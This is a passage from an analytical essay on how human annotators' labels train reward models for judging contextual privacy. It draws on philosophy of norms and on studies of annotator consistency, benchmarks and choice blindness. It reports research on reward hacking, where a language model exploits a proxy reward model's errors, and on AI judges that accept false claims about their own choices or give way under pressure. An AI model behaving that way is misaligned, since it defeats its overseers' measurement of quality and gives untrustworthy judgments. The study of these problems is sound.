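Held-out labels are even less useful when the annotators worked under poor conditions, because these labels have the same fault as the training labels. The thirty annotators who missed Dana's request are an example. A developer could reveal the error by showing them the request and asking them to judge again.

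Tamber and colleagues built a small version of this check into their interface. After an annotator submitted her labels, she saw an AI-written list of what each reply contained and could revise her answers. A revision suggests that she had overlooked something. But the annotators never saw the long record of searches and stored memories behind the replies, so they judged omissions largely by comparing the two replies. If both left out the same important detail, the annotators had little chance of noticing. A reward model trained on their omission labels would probably have failed to detect such omissions too.

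On almost every view of the norm, a label given in such conditions is defective. The main exception is a strict version of the authority view, on which the label still counts, just as legislators' votes on a bill count even if they haven't read it.

The other seventy annotators had read the request, but none works in Dana's office. If disclosure norms are local, a reward model could predict these annotators' judgments accurately and still be wrong about what is appropriate in that office. Finding the error would require asking Dana's colleagues, and someone would first have to decide that they were the right people to ask. Tamber and colleagues recruited annotators from more than twenty countries but required fluent English, and they warn that an agent trained on the results may underweight the expectations of users from underrepresented backgrounds.

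If harms and rights determine what is appropriate, nobody's judgment counts just because of where she works. It can still matter whom developers ask because, as Coyne notes, often only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. Someone who has had to listen to colleagues discuss her operation may notice a harm in reply B that the seventy annotators missed.

### Firm scores without settled answers

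A reward model scores every reply, including replies in situations nobody has considered. In the case where Dana has already told half the office, a reward model that scores reply A three points above reply B predicts that about 95% of people would prefer A. If considerate people who knew all the facts would split evenly, that prediction is badly wrong. Developers could discover the error by collecting many judgments of the case, but not from a single label, which would be consistent with almost any division of opinion.

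*Privacy Conductor* (2026) studies a system that controls which documents a language model may retrieve. Its test used 2,520 information flows generated from 105 documents and labeled by one annotator. The paper acknowledges that one annotator is not enough to distinguish an error by the model from ordinary human disagreement.

A score gap of zero would avoid the false confidence. But because the reward model gives each reply only one number, the gap would not show whether people are evenly divided, whether everyone considers the replies equally good, or whether the model has learned nothing useful about the case.

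Whether a firm score is an error also depends on why there is no settled answer. If acceptance makes the norm and the office has no custom for half-public news, there is no fact for a firm score to match. If the norm depends on what suitable judges would conclude, a firm score can be right even though nobody has judged the case, but only if those judges would agree. If harms and rights determine what is appropriate, one side of an evenly divided group may be right. A reward model that firmly favored the correct side would then be a good guide to what is appropriate despite predicting people's judgments poorly, though nobody could learn this from the labels.

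### Mistakes that every judge shares

In the earlier example of the office where managers gossip about junior staff's illnesses, suppose every annotator is careful, knows the facts, and thinks it fine for the assistant to tell a manager about a junior employee's operation. The reward model gives such replies high scores. If the replies are wrong, more labels will not reveal it, since each new label will repeat the mistake. An argument about who is harmed might reveal it, as might a complaint from the junior staff that the annotators had never taken seriously.

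If suitable judges make the norm, this situation cannot arise, provided that the annotators really are suitable and well placed.

This guarantee is narrower than it seems. Holton's *Bibliography*, the philosopher's annotated list of his own papers, summarises a 1992 argument that people are not in general infallible about response-dependent concepts. They are infallible only if the relevant response is a judgment, the judgment concerns the concept in question, and the people making it are the same class of people who use the concept.

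Each of these conditions can fail. The *Montgomery* test depends on what patients care about, not on which risks they judge to be material, so patients as well as doctors can be mistaken about which risks are material. Annotators who say which reply they prefer may not be judging which is more appropriate, and the sixteen who had read the request and still chose reply B may have meant only that it was more informative. If the concept of a proper disclosure at issue is the one shared by the people in Dana's office, outsiders can be wrong about it even if the office as a whole cannot.

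A reward model also fails the last condition, because it does not belong to the community whose judgments set the norm. Even if its scores were always right, they would not be right because the model gave them. So a reward model can be wrong about what is appropriate, even if appropriateness depends entirely on human judgment and the relevant people cannot be wrong about it.

Wright held that people's judgments determine which intentions they have, and that people therefore do not detect their intentions. Holton replies that the second claim does not follow from the first, even if the concept of intention works as Wright says. If the same is true of appropriateness, an annotator can detect that reply B is inappropriate even though judgments like hers help determine what the concept covers. We can therefore check her reliability without denying that the norm depends on people like her.

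### Having the last word

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the scorer in a game to explain why a ruling can be final without being infallible. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) describes his example, in which nobody can challenge the scorer's rulings, so for the purposes of the game the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But the scorer has a duty to apply the game's scoring rule, and that rule gives everyone else a reason to criticise a bad ruling. Hart contrasted this with a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the scorer chooses the score. People might enjoy playing it if the scorer were fairly consistent.

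The same question arises in courts, where more is at stake. The philosopher John Searle held that a verdict of "guilty" both describes a state of affairs and brings it about. The legal theorist Dick Ruiter objected that this view has a paradoxical result, because if a judge convicted someone who was not guilty according to the law, the verdict would make itself true.

*Final But Not Infallible* resolves the paradox by separating two discussions. In the dispute between the parties, the verdict is a declaration that ends the matter and makes the defendant legally guilty. In the discussion between the judge and the parties, the verdict is a claim that the judge has to justify and the losing party can attack on appeal. A false verdict remains valid until a court overturns it, and its falsity is a reason to do so.

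A reward model's scores are final in a similar sense. During training it scores far more replies than anyone could review, so its scores take effect whether or not a person would have agreed. If it scores reply B above reply A, the assistant may mention Dana's surgery until someone retrains the assistant. But the scores do not make it appropriate to mention the surgery, because on every view discussed so far, something other than the reward model determines what is appropriate.

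Developers would be playing scorer's discretion if they took "a better reply" to mean only "a reply with a higher score". They would come close to this if they reported a rise in the average score as proof that the assistant had become more discreet. Developers train the assistant to raise that average, so the average may rise even if the reward model is wrong about which replies are discreet.

*Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) describes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's related distinction between two weak senses of discretion and a strong one. An official has discretion in the first weak sense if the decision requires judgment and not just the mechanical application of a standard, and in the second if nobody else can review the decision. An official has strong discretion if the relevant authority has set no standard that binds the official. In Dworkin's example, a lieutenant orders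 a sergeant to pick "any five men" for a patrol, which gives the sergeant strong discretion. If the order is instead to pick the five most experienced, the sergeant has to use judgment but can pick the wrong men.

Developers cannot check a reward model's scores one at a time, so the scores are like decisions that nobody reviews. A standard can still apply to them, and they are final only because of how developers have arranged the training.

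### How much annotators decide under vague principles

Annotators also have discretion, and they have more when their instructions are vague. Shiner cites the legal theorist Frederick Schauer's point that rules distribute power. A parent who tells a child to go out and have fun gives the child most of the control, while one who specifies how far to go and when to phone keeps it. Telling annotators to choose the less harmful reply is more like the first instruction.

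Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this discretion in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. In their account, when someone compares two replies using a list of principles, the principles are in consensus if at least one favours a reply and none favours the other. Otherwise, the principles conflict or none favours either reply. In Dana's case, "be helpful" might favour reply B and "respect privacy" might favour reply A, so an annotator would have to decide which principle should prevail.

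The researchers applied 21 principles from an earlier project on public input to two datasets of human comparisons, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which reply better followed each principle. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, they agreed or had no bearing on the choice. Where they agreed, the annotators still preferred the reply that the principles disfavored 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in Peking University's.

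Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers applied their list afterwards. They also acknowledge that deciding whether a reply follows even one principle, such as "reject cruelty", can require discretion. GPT-4o's choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but GPT-4o had also determined the consensus.

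The human choices were errors if the designers meant the principles to bind the annotators and GPT-4o applied them correctly. But if the annotators' judgments help set the standard, frequent disagreement is evidence that the principles describe it badly. Some of the disagreement is presumably due to inattention, which would be an error either way.

The study also compared which principles tended to take priority when they conflicted. Reward models trained on the human choices ranked principles much as the annotators did, with 14% to 21% of pairs in a different order. Language models then trained with those reward models ranked 44% to 71% of pairs differently from the annotators. These figures were similar before the training, so it had not brought the language models' priorities closer to people's. A reward model can therefore reflect annotators' priorities fairly accurately and still not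 train a language model to share them. However, the researchers tested the language models by asking them to choose between two replies, and a model may write replies that do not match its choices.

### Experiments with a "gold" reward model

To measure errors exactly, researchers have sometimes stipulated what the truth is. The best-known example is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human comparisons, as the "gold" reward model. With its labels in place of human annotators' labels, they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, and optimised a language model to score well on each proxy.

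At first the gold score rose along with the proxy's score. With further optimisation the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score reached a peak and then fell, because the language model was increasingly exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. When the researchers generated many replies and kept the one that the proxy scored highest, the change in the gold score closely followed this formula:

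gold score = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score is highest when d = α/(2β), and selecting more aggressively beyond that point lowers it. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding formula was d(α − β ln d). With larger proxies, the gold score generally rose further before it fell.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, to imitate the noise in human data. Training several proxies and scoring replies cautiously when the proxies disagreed reduced the problem, and almost eliminated it when the researchers only selected among finished replies. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline with Direct Preference Optimization and related methods, which have no separate reward model.

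In these experiments, a reward model can make only one of the five errors, mispredicting the labels. The gold model gives the same answer every time, can score any reply a language model writes, and is correct by stipulation. If it scored replies higher for revealing people's surgery, revealing surgery would count as correct. The researchers were in effect playing scorer's discretion on purpose, which is a sensible way to study how optimisation exploits a proxy.

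Human labels do not provide a standard of this kind. People disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers, and developers cannot ask them about every reply that training produces. Even if developers could, they would still have to decide whose answers counted and under what conditions.

### How privacy benchmarks fix their answers

Designers of contextual privacy benchmarks have had to choose a standard for correct answers before they could score models. Some use the law. According to *MPCI-Bench* (2026), PrivaCI-Bench (2025) draws on statutes such as HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and the EU's GDPR. Lawyers can check such answers, but statutes leave most office discretion to custom, so a model could answer every legal question correctly and still gossip.

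Other benchmarks use an AI model's judgment. CIMemories (2025) contains ten invented people, each with 49 tasks, such as negotiating with a landlord, and an average of 147 personal attributes. For each of the about 72,000 pairs of task and attribute, the correct answer specifies whether sharing the attribute is appropriate. *Loose Lips* (2026), which extends the benchmark to conversations between two AI agents, explains that GPT-5 supplied these answers while playing three types of people from a well-known privacy survey: the fundamentalist, the pragmatic and the unconcerned. *Loose Lips* mostly uses a weighted combination of the three.

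Using personas at least accounts for the fact that people differ about privacy. But a model that fails this test has departed from GPT-5's prediction of how three kinds of people would answer, and the score doesn't show whether real people would agree with GPT-5. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the public release has no labels for a large part of the dataset, so the answers are also difficult to check.

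*CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in companies, checks its AI labels against human judgment. Company employees judged whether sharing each item was appropriate, without seeing the AI's label, and agreed with it 82.5% to 95.0% of the time. They had all completed corporate privacy training and a tutorial on contextual integrity, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned the same rules. The paper treats the agreement as confirmation that its labels are reliable, but also accepts that privacy norms follow "a distribution rather than a single truth". If so, high agreement among people with the same training does not show how widely those norms vary.

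*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that serve several users, reports a similar check with three annotators. Its labels for appropriateness matched the human majority on 86.5% of 599 items (Cohen's kappa 0.73). A model that always agreed with the majority would therefore be scored as wrong on more than one in eight of these items if the benchmark's labels were the standard. The comparison leaves out items without a clear majority, so it does not test the labels on those.

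*RedactionBench* (2026) describes a more general problem with datasets for removing personal information from text. Each dataset has its own categories of information to remove, so a high score may show that a system protects privacy or merely that it has learned the dataset's conventions.

Tamber and colleagues rely most directly on people, with at least three annotators for each test item. But those annotators judged only two replies per item, so the researchers gave their labels and explanations to AI judges, which assessed new replies. The annotations raised the AI judges' agreement about leaks from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71. Higher agreement alone would not show that the judges had become more accurate, since judges who read the same notes can copy the same mistakes.

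The researchers also compared the AI judges with their own gold labels for 60 replies. Without annotations, the judges' average agreement with the gold labels on leaks was 0.45. It rose to 0.54 when they saw annotations of the other reply in the pair, and to 0.59 when they also saw annotations of the reply they were judging. The annotators' own majority scored 0.62. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.67, when it saw annotations of only the other reply, but dropped to 0.59 when it also saw annotations of the reply it was judging. Sixty replies are too few to be confident that the added annotations lowered its agreement with the gold labels.

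## Selecting annotators as a stand-in for ideal conditions

A few researchers can label 60 replies with care, but a training set may need more than 100,000 labels. Firth's ideal observer is hypothetical, so developers hire ordinary people, try to improve the conditions they work in, and drop the labels of those who seem to fall short. Each of these procedures corresponds to a condition a philosopher might place on a suitable judge.

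| Condition on the judge | Usual procedure | What the developer has to assume | Independence condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive | Attention checks, minimum response times | That careful reading takes time | Met, unless the check is itself a disputed case |
| Informed | Fuller context, AI assistance | Which facts are relevant | Met only if relevance can be fixed without assuming the verdict |
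| Competent with the concept | Training, qualification tests | What the word means | Met by definitions, but not by worked verdicts |
| Settled in judgment | Repeat items | That both occasions deserve the same answer | Doubtful, and worse for items that are only similar |
| Suitable as a judge | Agreement with gold labels | The right answers | Not met |

The last column applies Wright's requirement that the conditions on a judge be stated without assuming which things are F. A procedure that fails this requirement may still be useful. If human judgment merely detects what is appropriate, testing annotators against known answers is as sensible as testing a thermometer in ice water. Failing the requirement is a problem for the claim that the selected annotators' judgments make the answer correct.

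### Attention, information and training

The simplest way to filter annotators is by response time. *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can learn social norms, recruited 31 people to review an AI judge's scores and excluded one for answering unusually fast. This filter doesn't depend on what a person answered, so it favours no particular verdict unless fast annotators happen to lean one way.

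Attention checks with a right answer need more care. If the instructions tell annotators to click B, anyone who clicks A was not reading them. But if the check is a case like Dana's, where the designers think reply A is obviously better, it also excludes attentive people who disagree.

To inform annotators, someone has to decide what to show them. The seventy had to see Dana's request for confidentiality. It is less clear whether they should also learn that Dana and the colleague are close friends, or that Dana once gossiped about the colleague's divorce. A developer who keeps adding facts until most people choose A has made the verdict part of the definition of "informed". A developer can avoid this by filling in Nissenbaum's five parameters for every case before anyone judges it. The list of parameters depends on a theory of what matters to privacy, but it does not determine which disclosures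 are appropriate.

AI assistance can easily go wrong here by making the judgment that the annotator is supposed to make. The note "reply B improperly reveals medical details" tells the annotator that the reply is wrong, whereas "reply B mentions surgery, and Dana asked for confidentiality" gives the same facts without a verdict.

Training is meant to ensure that annotators have the concept they are applying, as Wright's observer must have the concept of red. *ValueScope* (2024), a study of norms in Reddit communities, trained its annotators and repeatedly revised its guidelines "to reduce subjectivity". The annotators' agreement reached 0.56 on Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa. Such training removes some confusion about what a word covers, which is worth removing, but it may also remove real disagreement about the norm. Higher agreement after training does not show which of the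 two the training removed.

The concept being taught is hardest to separate from the trainer's opinions when the training consists of examples, because annotators learn both from the same verdicts. An early OpenAI project that Coyne describes, for instance, explained the task partly through about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves.

### Agreement with the developers' answers

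Suppose a developer includes Dana's case in a qualification test, with A as the gold label, and drops everyone who chooses B. Of the seventy informed annotators, 54 remain, and they all choose A. If the gold label were B, the other sixteen would remain, and they would all choose B. In terms of Enoch's watch, the developer is setting the watch by another clock instead of cleaning it, so the annotators' agreement is evidence only of what the developer thought. Wright's "morally suitable" judge had the same defect.

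Real tests are less blatant because they use different cases from the ones annotators will judge. A developer could restrict the test to cases that custom plainly settles, such as emailing Dana's medical file to the whole company. Someone who approves of that does not know how offices work, and the developer can exclude them without assuming anything about what to do once Dana has told half the office. I think this is a good defence of gold labels, as long as the designers keep disputed cases out of the test. But such a test shows only that annotators know the custom, so the well-mannered manager who sees no harm in gossip about junior staff would probably pass.

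In 2022, the two companies that did most to popularise RLHF took nearly opposite approaches. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers chose annotators partly for how often they agreed with the researchers themselves. According to Coyne, they used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. They also graded candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts and, after hiring, settled edge cases for the annotators in a shared chat room. They wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers". The filter makes sense for that purpose, because annotators who are only meant to extend the researchers' judgment don't need to be independent of it.

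Even so, the same hiring process asked candidates how well they could recognise speech that is sensitive for different groups. That ability is most useful when the researchers lack it, and in those cases a candidate who has it will sometimes disagree with them.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter on agreement. They banned a small number for very poor work and let the rest interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return on investment as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, so their own views could still reach the workers.

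*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time in Anthropic's dataset. A typical annotator with that score would have fallen below OpenAI's 75% cutoff. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that such a cutoff can exclude a large share of the people who would otherwise supply the labels.

Much less is public about how either company selects people today. Recent research concentrates on selecting AI judges, often with the same tests. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system for predicting which AI judges will be reliable on a given text. To train it, researchers count a judge's score as good if it falls within a set distance of a human expert's, so the expert's verdict is the gold label. *FairJudge* (2026) presents a method that rewards AI judges for giving consistent verdicts across evaluation formats. *JudgeProfile*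 (2026) points out that better perception "alone does not specify whose standards a judge should follow", and recommends stating which qualities take priority and how to resolve trade-offs. For the office assistant, the developer would have to decide in advance whether discretion outranks helpfulness, which is a large part of what it was asking the annotators.

### Filtering out annotators who contradict themselves

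A developer doesn't need a gold label to check whether annotators agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should run this check before combining people's answers. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people seemed to be answering without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

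Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' replies in conversation. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible) according to their own values. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they took 64% of the prompts from the middle of the range.

The reanalysis took pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36% of pairs were inconsistent (240 of 673). In PRISM, the rate was 20% in the main analysis (136 of 683), but 55% in a robustness check that applied the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of pairs.

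Some of the 136 PRISM pairs differed slightly in content, which could have explained the differences in ratings. The researchers therefore narrowed them to 44 cases in which one person had rated exactly the same reply, from the same model and to the same prompt, more than once. The ratings still differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

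| Researchers' explanation | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: the annotator had no preference | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache, rated 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference: the annotator built one on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the annotator misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's question, rated 47 and 1 |
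| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the table cannot show how common inconsistency is. Their criterion for a non-attitude also partly determined the explanations. They called a case a non-attitude when they could not imagine anyone having a preference about such content, so all eighteen greetings and similar pleasantries predictably fell into that category. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and none of those was a non-attitude. Cases like Dana's are probably more similar to these four than to the greetings.

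Researchers can drop an annotator who rates the same reply 10 and then 100 without knowing which rating is right, but they must assume that the right rating didn't change in between. This resembles the assumption of a stable shape, which violated Wright's independence condition. The assumption is mild when the text is fixed and the ratings are an hour apart. It is less mild when the gap is longer, but if the gap is very short, people can repeat their first answer from memory. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two ratings and using separate sessions where possible.

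The assumption is much stronger when the items are only similar. The researchers also examined seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that each of the other four had one prompt that was more harmful. On the supposedly equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. It is hard to see what view of harm would support both ratings.

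Another pair of prompts concerned disclosure. One asked how a school records and shares students' grades, and the other asked what personal details it typically records, such as names and grades. The researcher expected people to rate the second as more harmful because it covers more information. The average ratings fit this expectation, at 51 for the second and 28 for the first, but 7% of annotators rated the first as clearly more harmful, and the study counted their answers as violations. Those annotators may have been careless, or they may have noticed that only the first prompt asks how the school *shares* information, which on Nissenbaum's theory can matter more than how much it holds. A consistency check that depends on the researcher's view of which disclosure is worse still uses that view as a gold label.

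### The 13-point gap

The study's best-known results use yet another definition of inconsistency. Three AI models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept the assignments on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of that person's ratings drawn at random

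A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences.

They then split the annotators at the median by consistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and across all annotators, inconsistency and harm ratings correlated at −0.65. To see whether this would affect training labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

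That figure seems too high. The appendix reports that 17 labels flipped when the researchers drew only from the consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Together they make 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure apparently includes both. Keeping only the consistent half flips about 11% of labels. The 13 points are likewise the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose borderline prompts, so ordinary data would probably show fewer flips.

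Still, a filter that changes one label in nine does more than remove noise. If inconsistent annotators were just careless versions of the consistent ones, we would expect their errors to go in both directions, and removing them would barely change the average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from the shift towards stricter ratings that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. Calling it a bias implies that the stricter ratings are closer to the truth, but the study has no independent evidence of that.

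The ratio may even penalise careful reading. PluriHarms prompts range from harmless to dangerous, so an annotator who rates an innocent question about child safety 5 and a dangerous one 95 gets a high ratio for telling them apart. Rating every prompt on that theme 90 gives a ratio of zero, which counts as perfectly consistent. Comparing each person's ratings with random draws corrects for how much of the scale they use, but not for real differences in harm between prompts.

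Li and colleagues found that annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while those who were male, liberal or more educated were more lenient, though these and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predict inconsistency. The filter therefore probably does not exclude a demographic group, but it could still exclude people who share an outlook.

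One way to find out would be to show the lenient, inconsistent annotators their conflicting ratings and give them time to reconsider. If they became stricter, the filter would have made a correction that they later accepted themselves. If they became consistent but stayed lenient, the filter would have replaced their standard with a different one. Reanalyzing existing ratings cannot show which would happen.

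Ghafouri and colleagues reply to several other readings of their results:

- If the cause were inattention, better screening would fix it. They respond that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that they vary with wording and content.
- More elaborate statistical models of noise might absorb the problem. They respond that such models put a person with no view on the same scale as a person whose view depends on the framing, although only the second has anything to teach a reward model.
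- Existing methods may work well enough because errors average out. They respond that errors which lean one way do not.
- Repeating items costs money. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 job.
- Human feedback may matter less in future. They accept that this is possible but argue that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in other datasets, or whether filtering on consistency produces better reward models. Their reply is persuasive about inattention, but ruling out inattention makes it more likely that some excluded annotators meant what they said.

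### Annotators who do not recognise their own choices

Wu tested how firmly people hold their choices by adapting a 2005 psychology experiment. Johansson and colleagues had asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly switched the photographs, and then asked them to explain their choices. People noticed only 13% of the switches and often gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

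Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to justify the choice. In four of the 20 comparisons, the page showed the rejected reply instead. The page did not show the other reply or the letter the participant had clicked.

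Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected reply, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Some participants may have noticed more than they said. Forty percent showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine people described it in a questionnaire afterwards even though they hadn't objected to any of their own swaps.

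The experiment supports a narrower claim than Wu's conclusion that the context in which people are asked shapes the preferences that enter training. The swap happened after the participant had chosen, so the recorded choice was real, and forgetting which of two unfamiliar texts one preferred does not show that the preference was arbitrary. Asking people to judge the same pair again would have tested that more directly, but Wu did not do so. The result casts more doubt on people's explanations than on their choices. A developer might ask annotators for their reasons to check that they were informed and paying attention, but a fluent reason is poor evidence that the annotator had it in mind when choosing.

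AI judges did not solve the problem. Wu told fifteen models, all from before the current generation, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some seemed to rely on their own written reasoning to catch it. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The models gave way far more often under open pressure, changing their choice in a median of 91% of cases when told that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider.

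Wu also measured how unreliable labels affect a reward model by randomly reversing some of the training labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy on unaltered test comparisons by less than one percentage point. Reversing between 16% and 33%, depending on the model, halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected replies. Errors did more damage when they were concentrated in close cases. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, while reversing the clearest 30% changed 23%. Annotators are most likely to waver on close cases, and developers are least sure of the right label there.

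### How the question selects the response

Even a perfectly attentive and consistent annotator answers only the question they are asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared two questions that ought to have the same answer. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each banned three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. One group of annotators saw the rule and judged whether an item violated it. Another group never saw the rule and only reported whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if it had any banned feature. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 annotators in each group labeled each item.

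The people who only described features produced more violations. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 38% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. Telling the describers the purpose of the judgment, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, did not eliminate the difference.

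Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether someone broke a rule. Declaring that a dog's owner has broken the rules may harm someone, whereas calling a medium-sized dog "large" only describes it badly. The difference also affected trained models. Those trained on the descriptions and tested on direct judgments lost as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of their training labels had been corrupted.

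This matters for rubrics, which also divide a judgment into features. Annotators might agree that reply B mentions health and that Dana had asked for confidentiality, but hesitate to say that the assistant behaved inappropriately. A reward model built from the first two answers would be stricter than the people who gave them. Balagopalan and colleagues think the direct judgment is usually the right target, since it is what the system is supposed to reproduce, and they recommend collecting it under "carefully curated ideal conditions". They leave open whether a person should settle the facts before reaching a verdict or reach a verdict and then justify it.

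If human judgments make a disclosure appropriate, those judgments have to be about whether it is appropriate. Selecting better annotators does not help if the annotation form collects preferences or lists of features instead.

Later work found that the format matters even when the question stays the same. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators on a graduate computer-science course rate the quality of replies to 720 prompts from Anthropic's dataset on a scale of 1 to 5. At another time, the annotators chose between the two replies to a prompt or declared no preference. The preference implied by a person's ratings matched that person's direct choice 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved "no preference" in one format, and outright reversals were much rarer, at about 12%.

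Annotators agreed with one another about equally well in comparisons and in ratings, so the experiment does not support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. But the items that caused sharp disagreement differed between the two formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who discards ambiguous cases would therefore discard mostly different ones depending on the format.

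### Paying people to match the common answer

Economists have developed a question to measure shared norms specifically. In Krupka and Weber (2008), *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, 115 people read about someone dividing $10 with a stranger. They rated each possible division on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then picked one rated action at random and paid $5 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session.

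The payment gives people a reason to set aside their own opinions and report what they expect others to say. It also requires no gold label, because the experimenters never decide which rating is right. Krupka and Weber define a norm as a shared perception of what is appropriate, and they reason that this perception is the most obvious thing for people to coordinate on.

The experiment also varied how the situation was described. Some participants read about a person who starts with all $10 and can give some to a stranger. Others read about a person who starts with $5, as the stranger does, and can give money or take it. In both versions, the person can end up with $8 and the stranger with $2. Participants most often rated this outcome "somewhat inappropriate" when the person reached it by giving $2, but "very inappropriate" when the person reached it by taking $3.

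The ratings also helped predict what other people did with real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 18% of those who could only give split the money equally, compared with 37% of those who could also take.

Ghafouri and colleagues would count a large change in judgment between two equivalent descriptions as a defect in the annotator. Krupka and Weber treat such a change as a fact about the norm, because taking and giving are different acts even when everyone ends up with the same money. Both can be right about their own examples, but someone has to decide which cases differ only in wording. In disclosure cases, people often disagree about exactly this. Saying that Dana "is recovering" or that she "had surgery" may tell the colleague much the same thing, but an office might accept only the first.

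Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) later tested the method in *Identifying social norms using coordination games* by eliciting norms separately from people in the roles of giver, recipient and uninvolved third party. The answers did not depend on the role. If the same is true of disclosure, a developer who only wants to know an office's custom may not need to exclude the curious colleague, who could report what others expect even while hoping to hear about the surgery.

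The method measures what people think others will say, so under pluralistic ignorance, even with better screening, the answers will support a rule that hardly anyone privately cares about. That result is correct if a norm consists of what people expect of one another, as Lawless's theory implies, but not if it consists of what they would endorse on reflection.

The answers also depend on who is trying to match whom. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, note that researchers can adapt the method to any situation, but that it allows norms to vary arbitrarily between groups and settings. They propose calculating the norm in advance from how dissatisfied each outcome would leave everyone compared with the alternatives. Some of the variation in norms about office discretion is real, and a developer would want to capture it. But a developer who pays strangers to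 match one another's answers will learn how strangers imagine an office, and those answers may agree closely even if Dana's office is nothing like the one they imagine.

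## Combining judgments that disagree

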